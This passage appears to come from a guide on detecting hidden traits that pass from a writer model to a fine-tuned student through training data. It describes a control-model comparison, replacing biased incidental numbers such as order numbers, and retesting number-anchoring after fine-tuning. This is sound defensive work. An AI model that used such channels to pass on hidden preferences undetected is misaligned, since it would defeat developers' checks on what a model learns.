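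A control model is a more direct check. The developer fine-tunes a second copy of the student on data in the same format from a writer without the special system prompt, then asks both copies questions unrelated to the training task. Some questions should use the system prompt and format from training, because a preference may appear only under those conditions. If the original writer had no special prompt, the control data can come from another model.

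Incidental numbers should be counted separately, because instruction-tuned models choose "random" numbers very unevenly. Thousands of invoices written by one model could contain far too many order numbers with a 17 or a 42 in them. A simple program can replace the order numbers with evenly drawn ones, as long as it gives every mention of an order the same new number and leaves prices and totals alone. This removes the model's uneven choices from those fields, but the rest of the text could still pass on any other trait.

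After fine-tuning, the developer should repeat the test with low and high numbers in the prompt. Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model responded differently to the slot-machine numbers, so a result from before fine-tuning may no longer hold.
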